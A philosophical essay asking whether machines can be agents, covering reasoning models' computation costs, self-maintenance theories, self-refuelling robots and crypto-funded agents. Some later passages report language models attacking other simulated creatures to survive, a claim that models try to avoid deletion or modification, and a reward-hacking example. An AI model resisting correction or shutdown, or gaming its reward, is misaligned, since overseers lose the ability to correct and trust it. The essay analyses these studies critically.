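Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, come closer to counting their own computation. Nobody fixes the length of this working in advance. Its length in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, roughly measures how much computation the model does. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the working made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost of running models in reasoning mode.

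Reasoning models use more computation on harder problems. *OckBench* (2025) compared nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that token use generally rose as the share of correct answers fell. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens a model used on each question with the time people took to answer it. After correcting for question length, it found a clear correlation for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

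This is weaker evidence than it may seem that a system weighs how much computation it uses. A child doing long division writes more for longer numbers simply because the method has more steps. To show that a system does weigh its computation, one needs evidence that it stops when further work is no longer worth it.

Reasoning models have often misjudged how much computation a problem needs. In an example from *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, used 853 tokens to answer which of 3.8 and 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used 13. The paper attributes such overthinking to the way reasoning models are trained. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that receive a correct answer, discard it and go back to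 reasoning. It also reports cases of too little reasoning on complex problems.

Extra reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the best length on a set of mathematics problems ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest. When the model R1-32B stopped on its own after 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, it was right 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 per cent when it stopped after 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers forced the model to continue, so the drop probably isn't only because harder problems lead to longer answers.

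*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates useful reasoning from waste by defining a problem's difficulty, for a given model, as the shortest stretch of reasoning after which the model can answer correctly. By this definition, any further reasoning is unnecessary or harmful. This works well for measuring waste afterwards but is too strict a test of judgement, because a model can't verify with certainty that it already has the right answer. Checking may be worth the extra computation even when it doesn't change the answer.

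*OckBench* found that token use on rarely solved problems stayed variable and often large, so the models were not giving up early. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts this with people, who may fail quickly because they judge that further work has little value. It applies Russell and Wefald's idea that another step is worth taking only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. A person and a model could expect the same improvement from another minute's work and still differ about whether to continue, since the person has other uses for the minute. Persistence is therefore not necessarily a mistake. If training gave the model no reason to save tokens, it should continue as long as there is any chance of success.

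Training can teach a language model to match the amount of computation it uses to the difficulty of a problem. *When2Think* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose between answering directly and reasoning first. It reasoned on about 20 per cent of the easiest mathematics problems and more than 70 per cent of the hardest. On the hardest level it was as accurate as a comparison model while using 2,276 fewer tokens. Other models trained to save effort were worse at matching it to difficulty, and one used nearly the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems. Much of the evidence that models do this badly comes from small or older ones and may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

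Users can also ask for more or less effort, but this may not affect how a model divides its effort between problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting made little difference to how closely token use matched human effort, although it tested only two models from one family. *The Reasoning Tax* found that higher settings often brought a small gain in accuracy at considerable expense.

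For language-model agents, the line between thinking and acting is unclear. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses the value of computation to guide an agent that operates ordinary computer programs through their windows and buttons. The agent must weigh further reasoning against calling a tool, gathering more evidence or checking that its last action worked. But it may have to click on something to see more of a page, and a tool that returns information may also change what is on the screen. The agent therefore has to account for how its thinking affects the world, as well as for the computing time it uses.

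A better test of whether a model takes the cost of computation into account would be to change the price of tokens. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes randomly varying how many tokens a model may use on the same problem, to measure how much extra reasoning helps. One could then tell the model that tokens had become more expensive. If it cut back mainly on problems where extra reasoning helped least, the cost would be affecting its decisions. If it wrote less on every problem, it would look more like it was following an instruction to be brief.

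### The scheduler objection

Even a model that passed this test would have something in common with an operating system's scheduler, the software that decides which program gets the processor next. Linux has a version for phones that estimates how much energy a task would use on each core and generally sends it to the core where the total is lowest. It takes the energy used by computation into account many times a second, but hardly anyone thinks it is an agent.

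A defender of the cost condition can correctly point out that the scheduler mostly counts the cost of running other programs, whereas an agent must bear the cost of its own computation. But an engineer could make the scheduler time itself and switch to a simpler rule whenever its own calculations took too long. The scheduler would then count its own costs too, and it is hard to believe that this small change would make it an agent.

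Perhaps the criterion should require a system to estimate whether more computation would lead to a better choice, rather than just apply a formula. That would exclude the scheduler and the mail sorter. But Russell and Wefald's Othello program estimated the value of its own search steps in 1989, and it seems no more of an agent than other game-playing programs of the time.

A more promising reply is that a system counts costs on its own behalf only if the rate at which it trades one thing against another reflects what matters to it. A scheduler that trades energy against speed uses a rate of exchange that engineers supplied. Ortega and Braun's β is a rate of this kind. In a reasoning model, the rate comes from training and perhaps from the user's effort setting. However, evolution presumably had a lot to do with how tiring people find mental arithmetic, and people are still agents. The reply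 therefore needs an account of when a value that came from outside has become the system's own. The goal condition is supposed to provide that account, so on this reply counting costs cannot identify agents without the goal condition.

One can also accept that the scheduler is an agent. Franklin and Graesser were willing to call a thermostat an agent, and anyone who thinks agency comes in degrees can say the scheduler has a little. But then weighing the cost of computation is a useful skill that agents tend to have, like planning, and it no longer distinguishes them from other machines.

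The remaining option is to say that the cost condition is mainly about whether a system bears the consequences of its energy use, not whether it keeps count of that use. If a phone's scheduler miscalculates and drains the battery, the owner recharges it. A bacterium calculates nothing, but it dies if it keeps using more energy than it takes in.

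## The argument that an agent must maintain itself

A calculator stays intact when its battery runs out and works again once someone replaces the battery, but a bacterium that runs out of energy eventually falls apart, and sugar will not revive it. Many philosophers and biologists think this difference separates agents from other machines. If they are right, a machine bears the cost of computation only if its survival depends on the energy it uses and it helps to obtain that energy.

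### How a cell builds itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-making. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes an autopoietic system as a network that keeps producing the parts it is made of. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue.

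Kauffman (2020), in *Answering Schrödinger’s “What Is Life?”*, uses a cannon to explain the physics. If gunpowder explodes on a flat plate next to a cannonball, most of the energy escapes as heat and the ball hardly moves. Inside a cannon, the barrel leaves the ball only one way to go, so the explosion does useful work on it. The barrel is a constraint, meaning that it channels the release of energy. But someone had to do work to make the barrel, and that work needed constraints too. Kauffman calls this the work-constraint cycle: work requires constraints, and making constraints usually requires work. People complete the cycle for cannons and cars, whereas a cell completes it for itself:

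```
process 1, channelled by A, builds B
process 2, channelled by B, builds C
process 3, channelled by C, builds A
```

In a closure of constraints, the parts together build the whole set, though no part builds itself. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio defined this arrangement exactly in 2015, and *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* summarises their definition. A constraint alters a process without changing while the process runs, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out intact. Constraint A depends on constraint B if B channels a process that produces A. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on another member and helps to produce another.

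The timescale matters because enzymes eventually wear out, and the cell has to replace them. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives the example of an amoeba's outer membrane. The membrane is a lasting barrier that controls what gets in and out, but the amoeba's molecules also continually produce and repair it.

Closure requires more than feedback, as *The Triadic Principle of Biology* points out. A thermostat and a heater influence each other, but neither makes the other. In a free-living cell, the main steps do make one another possible:

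1. Metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, lipids and the building blocks of DNA.
2. In the carefully regulated interior of the cell, proteins fold into their working shapes and lipids assemble into membranes.
3. The membrane, with transport proteins embedded in it, controls what enters and leaves. This keeps the interior in the condition that folding and metabolism need.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, works through a simpler case, a protocell with three internal chemicals:

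```
A      →  B + W       W = waste
B      →  C + M       M = membrane molecule
C + F  →  2A          F = food
```

Each full cycle converts one A and one food molecule into two As, a membrane molecule and some waste. If B produces membrane too slowly, the protocell bursts or disintegrates. The membrane must let food in slowly enough to avoid bursting, but fast enough to keep the reactions going. The right rate for each process therefore depends on what the rest of the protocell needs, not on an engineer's specification. According to Barandiaran, the protocell starts to act when it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings to meet those needs, for example by controlling what crosses the membrane or moving toward food.

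Unlike Millikan's theory, this account gives parts functions without appealing to their history. A heart's function is to pump blood because the organs that keep it alive, such as the lungs, depend on that blood. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from the moment it started beating, even though Swampman is a chance duplicate with no past. Cuciniello gives the example of a goat born with two legs. The goat is defective by the standard of what evolution selected, but if it survives, its parts meet this account's standard.

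### The argument

The case against programs as agents runs as follows:

1. An agent acts on its own behalf.
2. Nothing is on a system's behalf unless things can go better or worse for that system.
3. Things can go better or worse for a system only if its existence depends on what it does.
4. A program's existence does not depend on what it does.
5. So programs are not agents.

Self-maintenance would explain what makes an agenda a system's own, which Franklin and Graesser left unexplained. A thermostat keeps the room at eighteen degrees, but a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat.

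The third premise owes much to the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1966 of the "needful freedom" of living things. A stone can persist without doing anything, but a cell constantly replaces its own material. It doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it dies if it stops finding new ones. Barandiaran takes from Jonas the idea that freedom and need grow together. An animal that can go looking for food has more options than a bacterium, but it also needs energy for its muscles and senses.

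Ezequiel Di Paolo, who wrote the 2009 definition of agency with Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde, made the premise more precise. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) describes his two main notions, precariousness and adaptivity. A network is precarious if its processes would break down without one another's support. Precariousness alone gives a system only one standard, staying alive, which a half-starved bacterium meets as well as a well-fed one. Adaptivity adds a standard of better or worse. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive and to changes that take it further away, and it turns back before reaching those limits. A bacterium that swims toward sugar while it still has reserves is adaptive in this sense.

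### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, uses this argument against the whole idea of AI agents. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* contrasts organisms and algorithms in three ways:

| | Organisms | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Their own self-manufacture | The people who supply instructions, objectives and data |
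| Software and hardware | Each produces the other | Engineers keep them as separate as possible |
| World they deal with | Large: most problems are ill-defined | Small: every problem is well-defined |

Genes illustrate the second contrast. A gene has an effect only if enzymes read it, and other genes code for those enzymes. The enzymes work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell and isn't encoded in the genes. A cell's "software" therefore builds the "hardware" that runs it. An algorithm, by contrast, "can be stored, erased, and reloaded indefinitely without affecting its performance", and this is Jaeger's main support for the fourth premise.

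*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops the third contrast. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters in its situation, which depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A paramecium, which is a single cell, and a porpoise both live in water. At the paramecium's size water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through, whereas the porpoise hardly notices the stickiness and has to deal with the flow. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system without goals, so algorithms never face the problem of relevance. Engineers can give a machine a substitute for motivation, but on this view real motivation comes only from precariousness. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that agency is not, at heart, a form of computation.

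Jaeger also made predictions about what AI would be able to do, and these have held up poorly. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms could not use common sense or deal with ambiguity and ill-defined problems, and that he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. He also wrote that there are "no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". The language models of 2026 explain puns, and language-model agents turn vague requests into workable plans, often filling in details the user forgot to mention. Jaeger expected AI to keep relying on people to mediate its effects on the world, but agents now operate other software without anyone approving each step.

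Jaeger could reply that all this is still mimicry. That might defend his claim that these systems have no goals of their own, but it can't defend predictions about what they would be able to do. Their success also weakens the third contrast. If a system confined to a small world can handle ill-defined problems this well, then either its world isn't small or being confined to one is less of a handicap than he thought. The first contrast still holds because it doesn't depend on performance, and a language model could write perfect plans and still have nothing at stake in them.

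### Does having something at stake require being able to die?

The third premise is false if "what it does" means a system's actions. A paralysed patient may breathe with a ventilator, get food through a tube and communicate by blinking. Nothing the patient chooses to do keeps them alive, yet they can refuse a treatment or ask a visitor to stay, and their life can go better or worse.

A defender can point out that the patient's cells are still making proteins and repairing membranes, and the equipment has taken over only a few tasks. This saves the premise if "what it does" includes metabolism. But the premise then no longer connects survival with action, because the patient stays alive through metabolism and acts by blinking. A machine that repaired its own circuits while its program played chess would also satisfy the revised premise, and it isn't obvious why the repairs would make its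 moves actions.

An immortal being is a more direct counterexample. Homer's gods cannot die, but they want things, scheme to get them and suffer when they fail. Such beings may be impossible, but stories about them don't contradict themselves as a story about a married bachelor would. A toothache is also bad for the person who has it even if it doesn't threaten their life, and it would hurt just as much if they were certain to live forever. Perhaps, then, things can go badly for a system because it can feel, or because it has desires that events can frustrate, whether or not it can die.

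One reply is that animals feel pain and want things only because their ancestors could die. This is probably true, but it makes precariousness part of the history of agents on Earth rather than a requirement for being one. Another reply is that things other than staying alive can be precarious. Kiverstein and colleagues describe self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, such as habits, which also depend on continued activity. An immortal violinist would lose her skill if she stopped practising, so something about her would still be precarious. But if this is enough, a robot without a metabolism could qualify as an agent. Di Paolo proposed such patterns as a strategy for robotics, where machines that produce their own bodies have proved difficult to build.

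Self-sacrifice is a weak objection to the argument. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and a hunger striker may knowingly starve to death. Jaeger attributes most such cases in animals to benefits for relatives. This explains why stinging evolved, but it suggests that the bee acts for the hive rather than for itself. A better answer is that, under the third premise, a system must have a precarious existence to have anything at stake, but its actions don't all have to aim at survival. The hunger striker's existence is certainly precarious. The example does count against the stronger claim that staying alive is every organism's primary goal, but Jaeger himself allows exceptions to that claim.

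The example of the hunger striker also shows that the first premise is ambiguous. Acting "on one's own behalf" can mean acting for one's own benefit or acting for one's own reasons. Agents often do things that don't benefit them, so the first premise is plausible only in the second sense. But then the second premise is no longer obvious, because a system might have reasons without being able to benefit from anything. Someone who defends the argument needs to show that this is impossible, and I think this is the largest gap in the argument.

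A candle flame poses the opposite problem. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that keeps it burning, so its existence depends on what it does, but hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. The argument treats precariousness as necessary for agency, not sufficient, so the flame doesn't refute it. But the flame does cast doubt on whether precariousness creates anything at stake, since a draught doesn't seem bad for a flame in the way that poison is bad for a bacterium. *A Tale of Two Principles* reports that Varela's theory of closure, and a related one by the biologist Robert Rosen, do not clearly separate living things from flames or even from the water cycle. Closure of constraints separates them more clearly, because it requires several parts that do different jobs and produce one another. Barandiaran adds that a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

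Even a cell's needs do not establish norms by themselves. A cell that stops removing waste will die, but this means it *ought* to remove waste only if its survival already counts as good. Cuciniello, who thinks closure can explain biological purpose, calls this way of deriving norms "still contentious". She adds that in the simplest version of the theory, persisting means staying the same, which fits a heart and lungs that keep each other going but not a growing embryo. Versions that allow an organism to reorganise itself handle growth better, but in her view they have trouble explaining purpose in purely natural terms. A theory of agency faces this problem too, because people often act to change themselves.

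The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of one way to have something at stake than as proof that it is the only way. It supports the cost condition to that extent. We know that organisms have something at stake, plausibly in part because they depend on their own activity.

### Could a program depend on what it does?

The fourth premise is true of most software, since a spreadsheet stays on the disk whether or not anyone opens it. But being able to store programs isn't enough to establish the premise, because laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years, and a frozen bacterium isn't using energy to persist either. The premise should be judged by whether a system depends on its own activity while it is running.

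For Jaeger, staying alive comes first and other goals grow out of it. *Against Coercion* (2026) reverses this order and starts with a machine's long-term goals. To achieve them, the machine has to keep operating, so it must track whether it will, and this gives it a functional analogue of self-preservation. The paper adds that current language models already try, to some degree, to avoid deletion or modification. But on this account survival is only a subgoal, and a machine that could achieve its goal better by being deleted would have no reason to resist. Self-preserving behaviour of this kind may be evidence that a system has goals, but it doesn't show that the system has anything at stake.

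Functionalists, who think that minds depend on organisation and not on any particular material, have a more basic objection. Closure is a kind of organisation, so software should be able to have it. Jaeger concedes much of this. John von Neumann's work, published in 1966, showed how patterns could reproduce themselves in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. Some programs also rewrite their own rules. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss a very small example called Bittorio, a ring-shaped cellular automaton that switches between two stable patterns depending on whether it meets an odd or an even sequence. Varela and his colleagues presented it as an autonomous system, though one without meaningful experience.

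The usual reply is that a simulated metabolism doesn't feed anything, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Suppose a computer simulates Barandiaran's protocell in full detail. If the simulated food runs out, the simulated protocell bursts, but the computer keeps running because its electricity comes from the wall.

But some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated game of chess is a game of chess, and a simulated calculator gives correct sums. The rejoinder works only if agency is more like digestion than like chess, which functionalists deny. It is stronger if it concerns what the program produces. If an operating system will delete a program that stops rewriting itself, the program's existence depends on what it does. But the program lacks closure, because it produces neither the processor nor the operating system that channel its activity. The difference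 may be one of degree, since no organism produces everything it needs either (people can't make vitamin C), but a cell makes most of the parts that channel its energy, while this program makes almost none.

The argument's conclusion is also limited to programs. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish the claim that a computer can model a system from the claim that the system itself computes. A steam engine's governor regulates the engine's speed without calculating anything, although a computer could calculate what the governor will do. So even if agency isn't computation, a machine could be an agent because of what it does besides running a program. *OpenLife* (2026) applies a similar standard to language-model agents, taking lifelike autonomy to mean acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence.

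### Norms from free energy

Some researchers hope to give machines norms by using the free-energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It holds that organisms act to stay in the states they "expect" to be in, roughly as a fish expects to be in water. They do this by keeping a quantity called free energy low:

```
free energy  =  −ln p(o)  +  D

p(o) = probability that the system's model gives to what it senses
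D    = how far its beliefs are from the best ones its model
       allows, given what it senses (never negative)
```

Suppose a bacterium's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to sensing food and 0.1 to sensing none. If its beliefs are as good as they can be, D is zero, and its free energy is 0.11 when it senses food and 2.30 when it does not. Sensing no food is therefore a kind of error relative to its model, and a bacterium that acts to lower its free energy will swim toward food.

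Kiverstein and colleagues think this could help engineers design artificial agents with values of their own. They acknowledge that the mathematics also fits swinging pendulums, which one can describe as inferring each other's motion. They therefore also require the system to choose actions by the free energy it expects. In one simulation, a bacterium learned to swim toward food this way.

Critics have raised two technical objections. A system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of how it got there, whereas learning and growth can change an organism permanently. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues also argue that the mathematics applies only to systems whose interactions with their surroundings are symmetrical, and an agent is supposed to be the source of its interactions. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system could retain its history by continually approaching steady states without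 settling into one. As far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models this would require.

The source of the 0.9 seems more important. In a real bacterium it would presumably reflect what the metabolism needs, but in a simulation a programmer chooses it. An engineer could likewise build a refrigerator with a model that "expects" four degrees. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. Minimising free energy lets a system evaluate its behaviour, but does not make the standard its own. Kiverstein and colleagues largely accept this, and look to theories of self-maintenance to explain what would.

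### Mortal computation

*Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a machine whose software, unlike an ordinary digital computer's, is inseparable from its hardware, so everything the machine has learned disappears when the hardware fails. Such a machine would have something to lose that an ordinary program doesn't.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, defends a stronger requirement, that the physical flow of energy in the hardware must itself carry out the system's thinking. Kiefer argues that living things use the random thermal motion that ordinary chips suppress, and that their desires consist partly in this restlessness, which drives them to act without being programmed to. On this view, digital "agents" lack this kind of motivation. He thinks this helps explain reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example,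 a cleaning robot might switch off its camera because it is rewarded when it sees no mess.

This is weak evidence, because people also leave bills unopened to avoid seeing what they owe. Being tied to one piece of hardware doesn't give a system anything at stake either. The tune of a unique music box disappears when the box breaks, but nothing the box does helps prevent that. Being copyable also wouldn't remove what is at stake. If someone made a perfect copy of a woman, she would still have good reason to avoid being hit by a bus.

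Kiefer treats fire as a minimal form of life and admits that such a broad view seems to exclude nothing. He answers that current AI models contain no coherent self-organising system at the scale at which people attribute intelligence to them. That may well be true, but it is a claim about organisation, and it would apply equally to a noisy analogue computer that did nothing to maintain itself.

### Symbols that build their own readers

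López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start their theory of agency from semantic closure, the physicist Howard Pattee's idea of a system in which symbols help build the interpreters that maintain and use them. DNA, for example, does nothing unless something reads it, and it encodes the proteins that do much of the reading.

López-Díaz and Gershenson add that this loop has to unfold in time. Each part of a cell acts at one rate and wears out at another, and the cell has to replace it before it fails. What happens in the cell now therefore prepares for what it will need later, which they regard as a primitive form of anticipation. They use this to distinguish four properties that other theories often run together:

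- Autonomy is the ability to regenerate one's own constraints from within.
- Goal-directedness is activity that tends to keep the system viable.
- Agency is the use of internally generated anticipation to change how the system interacts with its surroundings.
- Open-endedness is the ability to remake the standards and abilities on which future survival depends.

They criticise the 2009 account of Barandiaran and colleagues for treating stable, goal-directed behaviour as enough for agency, when flames and thermostats can be stable too. This seems unfair, since that account also requires the norm to come from the system's own organisation. However, requiring anticipation does add something to that account, and it explains more clearly why a flame is not an agent.

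Their theory is also more open to machines than Jaeger's. They hold that closure doesn't depend on any particular material, so a nonliving system could be an agent if it had comparable closure, norms and anticipation. Today's machines fall short because people still repair them, set their goals and interpret their symbols, but López-Díaz and Gershenson attribute this to current engineering rather than to a limit in principle.

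A language-model agent already has a small part of such a loop. Its weights are symbols of a sort, and if it can write code, it can improve some of the software that reads them. But it doesn't make or repair the chips it runs on, and if it broke the software, an engineer could restore an earlier copy. To complete more of the loop, a machine would have to get its own energy and replace its own parts.

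## Machines that must pay for their own running

A machine that gets its own energy is easier to build than one that replaces its own parts, and engineers have worked on the easier problem for decades. The psychologist Masanao Toda described this problem in a thought experiment about a robot whose owners send it to a distant planet to mine ore. The robot runs on fungus it finds there, so it will run out of fuel if it only mines.

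### Robots that refuel themselves

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied the cycle of work and refuelling that any such robot has to repeat. The obvious policy is to refuel whenever the battery falls below a fixed level, but this ignores how far away the fuel is. A better rule combines the robot's deficit with cues that fuel is near. As an illustration, suppose a robot multiplies the two and refuels if the result is more than 3:

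```
deficit 6 × cue 0.2 (charger far away)  =  1.2   keep working
deficit 6 × cue 0.9 (charger close by)  =  5.4   refuel
deficit 4 × cue 0.9 (charger close by)  =  3.6   refuel
```

In the last case, the robot recharges early because it happens to be passing a charger. Its battery powers both its wheels and its processor, so the robot needs that energy to compute and helps to supply it by driving to the charger. But it does not take into account how much energy its computation uses, because its rule responds only to how much charge is left, whatever used up the rest.

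Ioannis Ieropoulos, John Greenman and Chris Melhuish developed the EcoBot robots in Bristol in the 2000s. The robots needed no charger because they ran on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food and pass electrons to an electrode. EcoBot-II could run for days on a handful of dead flies, but its cells produced so little power that it had to store charge between short movements toward a light. People put the flies in by hand. A later version, EcoBot-III, took in food and water and got rid of its waste without help.

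EcoBot-III is closer to a closure of constraints than a robot with a charger is, because the robot feeds the bacteria and the bacteria power the robot. However, only the bacteria rebuild themselves, and the robot cannot use food to repair a broken wheel.

### Reward as the relief of a need

A robot can run out of fuel without having anything like hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offered a mathematical account of what hunger adds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody decides what earns a reward. In their theory, the reward depends on the state of the learner's body. The body has a set point, such as an ideal level of blood glucose, and the learner's drive is its distance from that point. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

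```
drive:    D(h) = |h* − h|         h* = set point,  h = present level
reward:   r = D(before) − D(after)

set point 10, level 4, meal worth 3:
          r = |10 − 4| − |10 − 7| = 6 − 3 = 3
```

A meal worth 6 would give a reward of 6. A meal worth 8 would overshoot the set point and give only 4.

In this simple version, the same small meal is worth as much to a nearly full animal as to a starving one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a curved measure of drive, which also covers several needs at once:

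```
D = ( Σ |h_i* − h_i|^n )^(1/m),   with n > m > 1
```

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. The meal worth 3 gives a reward of 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4, but only 9 at level 7. If the animal also has a water deficit of 6, the reward for the same meal at level 4 drops from 27 to about 14. This fits the observation that an urgent need makes other rewards less attractive.

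The theory also explains why animals should prefer rewards sooner. Suppose a learner at level 4, using the simple measure, can either eat back up to 10 today or let its level fall to 1 and eat back up to 10 tomorrow. If it values all days equally, the two plans are equally good, even though the second brings it close to starving, because the first gives +6 and the second gives −3 and then +9. If tomorrow's rewards count for 90 per cent of today's, the second plan is worth only 5.1. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps discounted deviations from the set point smallest.

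A learner of this kind can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop faded away, because the animals learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner learned the same response when its only reward was for staying near its set point.

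In this theory of animals, the level stands for something the animal will die without. In a simulation, the level is a number, and the computer keeps running if that number falls to zero, as with the simulated protocell. The learner does not track the energy it uses to compute or depend on the food it finds.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register damage and regulate its own condition. They thought a machine with something to lose might develop an equivalent of feeling, and with it better judgement about what to do. They described a research programme and did not report a working robot. Their proposal concerns the body's survival, not the resources that computing uses, although a robot with its processor inside a fragile body would need that body to keep computing.

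### Language models in survival games

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in charge of simulated creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving takes two units of energy, staying put or sending a message takes one, and a food source gives 50. Creatures can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. They die when they run out of energy. The prompt explains how creatures can die but does not tell the models to survive.

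In the harshest test, two creatures started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83 per cent. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had six trials, which would make 83 per cent five out of six.

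Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 per cent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. They suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But a drive that one sentence can largely switch off seems more like a response to how the prompt described the situation, since telling a starving man that he is playing a game doesn't make him less hungry. This fits their other suggestion, that the models picked up survival reasoning from human writing.

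In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when there was a safe path. When the only route crossed a poison zone, GPT-4o and three other models each complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. The refusals are weak evidence of self-preservation, because the prompt warned that a creature stepping on poison would "die soon", and a model might have stayed out because it expected to die before reaching the treasure.

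Creatures in this world use energy to move and send messages, but not to think. A model could reason for a thousand words about whether to step left, and its creature would lose no more energy than if the model had decided at once. The simulation therefore tests how models behave when a story includes starvation, but it does not test the cost condition.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) simulated worlds in which language-model agents lost energy each time they called their models. Each world had six agents and lasted 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 per model call. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a computer-security puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. An agent that ran out of energy could take no further part.

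In the twelve worlds of the main comparison, agents called their models 18,349 times over 791 agent-days, or about 23 times a day each. Those calls used 1.9 units per agent per day, nearly two-fifths of what an agent needed to run. An agent that earned nothing would have lasted about eight days, and the average agent lasted eleven. Together, the agents earned 944 units, roughly a quarter of what they used. Solving every puzzle would have brought in 70 units a day, more than twice what six agents needed.

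In the most informative comparison, agents in four worlds could still see their energy balances and send energy to one another, but running out had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, with nearly all of the drop in the two worlds that used GPT. Deleting the instruction to survive, while keeping the consequences of running out, hardly changed how often agents rescued each other. Behaviour here therefore depended more on the actual effects of energy than on how the prompt described it. However, Zhang and Shang did not separately vary how much energy a model call used. An agent that is running low can look for more work without thinking less, so the results do not show that any agent took into account the energy its own thinking used.

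### Agents with wallets

In 2026 several projects replaced simulated energy with money. Conway Research's *Automaton* gives a language-model agent a cryptocurrency wallet, a rented computer and a first instruction from its creator. The agent switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often when its balance runs low, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. Its fixed rules rank avoiding harm above survival. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, described the design's goal as survival rather than completing tasks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in comments that ForkLog reported in February 2026. He thought that putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback was bad for the world, and that for now such agents would produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems.

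Conway Research advertises Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but its project page gives no figures for how many agents have earned anything or how long they lasted. The software also includes a command that lets the creator add money. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted under the name Fortune Cat, is presented as the work of an agent that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 left. Even if an agent did write it, the balance isn't evidence of earnings, because it may be left over from money somebody put in.

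PetriLabs was a proposal to give ten agents $10 each and record what happened until they ran out of money. Its solo developer asked for $20,000 on Manifund, a site for funding projects. He had built the software and tried its contracts on a test network, but reported no results. His forecasts were inconsistent. He called the death of all ten agents in the first week his baseline expectation, but also predicted that 30 to 50 per cent would be alive at day 30. The budget included $8,000 to rent ten containers for six months, or about $4.40 a day for each. An agent that paid this rate from its $10 would last just over two days, even if it spent nothing on inference.

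*AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (build or die, 2026), the promotional page of a platform that hosts such agents, gives figures for their spending. The eight highest-spending agents had used a total of $51.73 over 3,268 wakings, or about 1.6 cents per waking. They sold small services, such as cryptocurrency prices, mostly for about a cent a call. The page says that agents can earn money and that "many do", but it gives no revenue figures. The busiest service listed, which tracks transfers between blockchains, had received 32 calls at one cent each, so it had earned at most about 32 cents. Its agent had spent $6.96 in 37 days, so these earnings covered less than 5 per cent of its costs. If an agent runs out of money, its owner has 24 hours to rescue it with another deposit.

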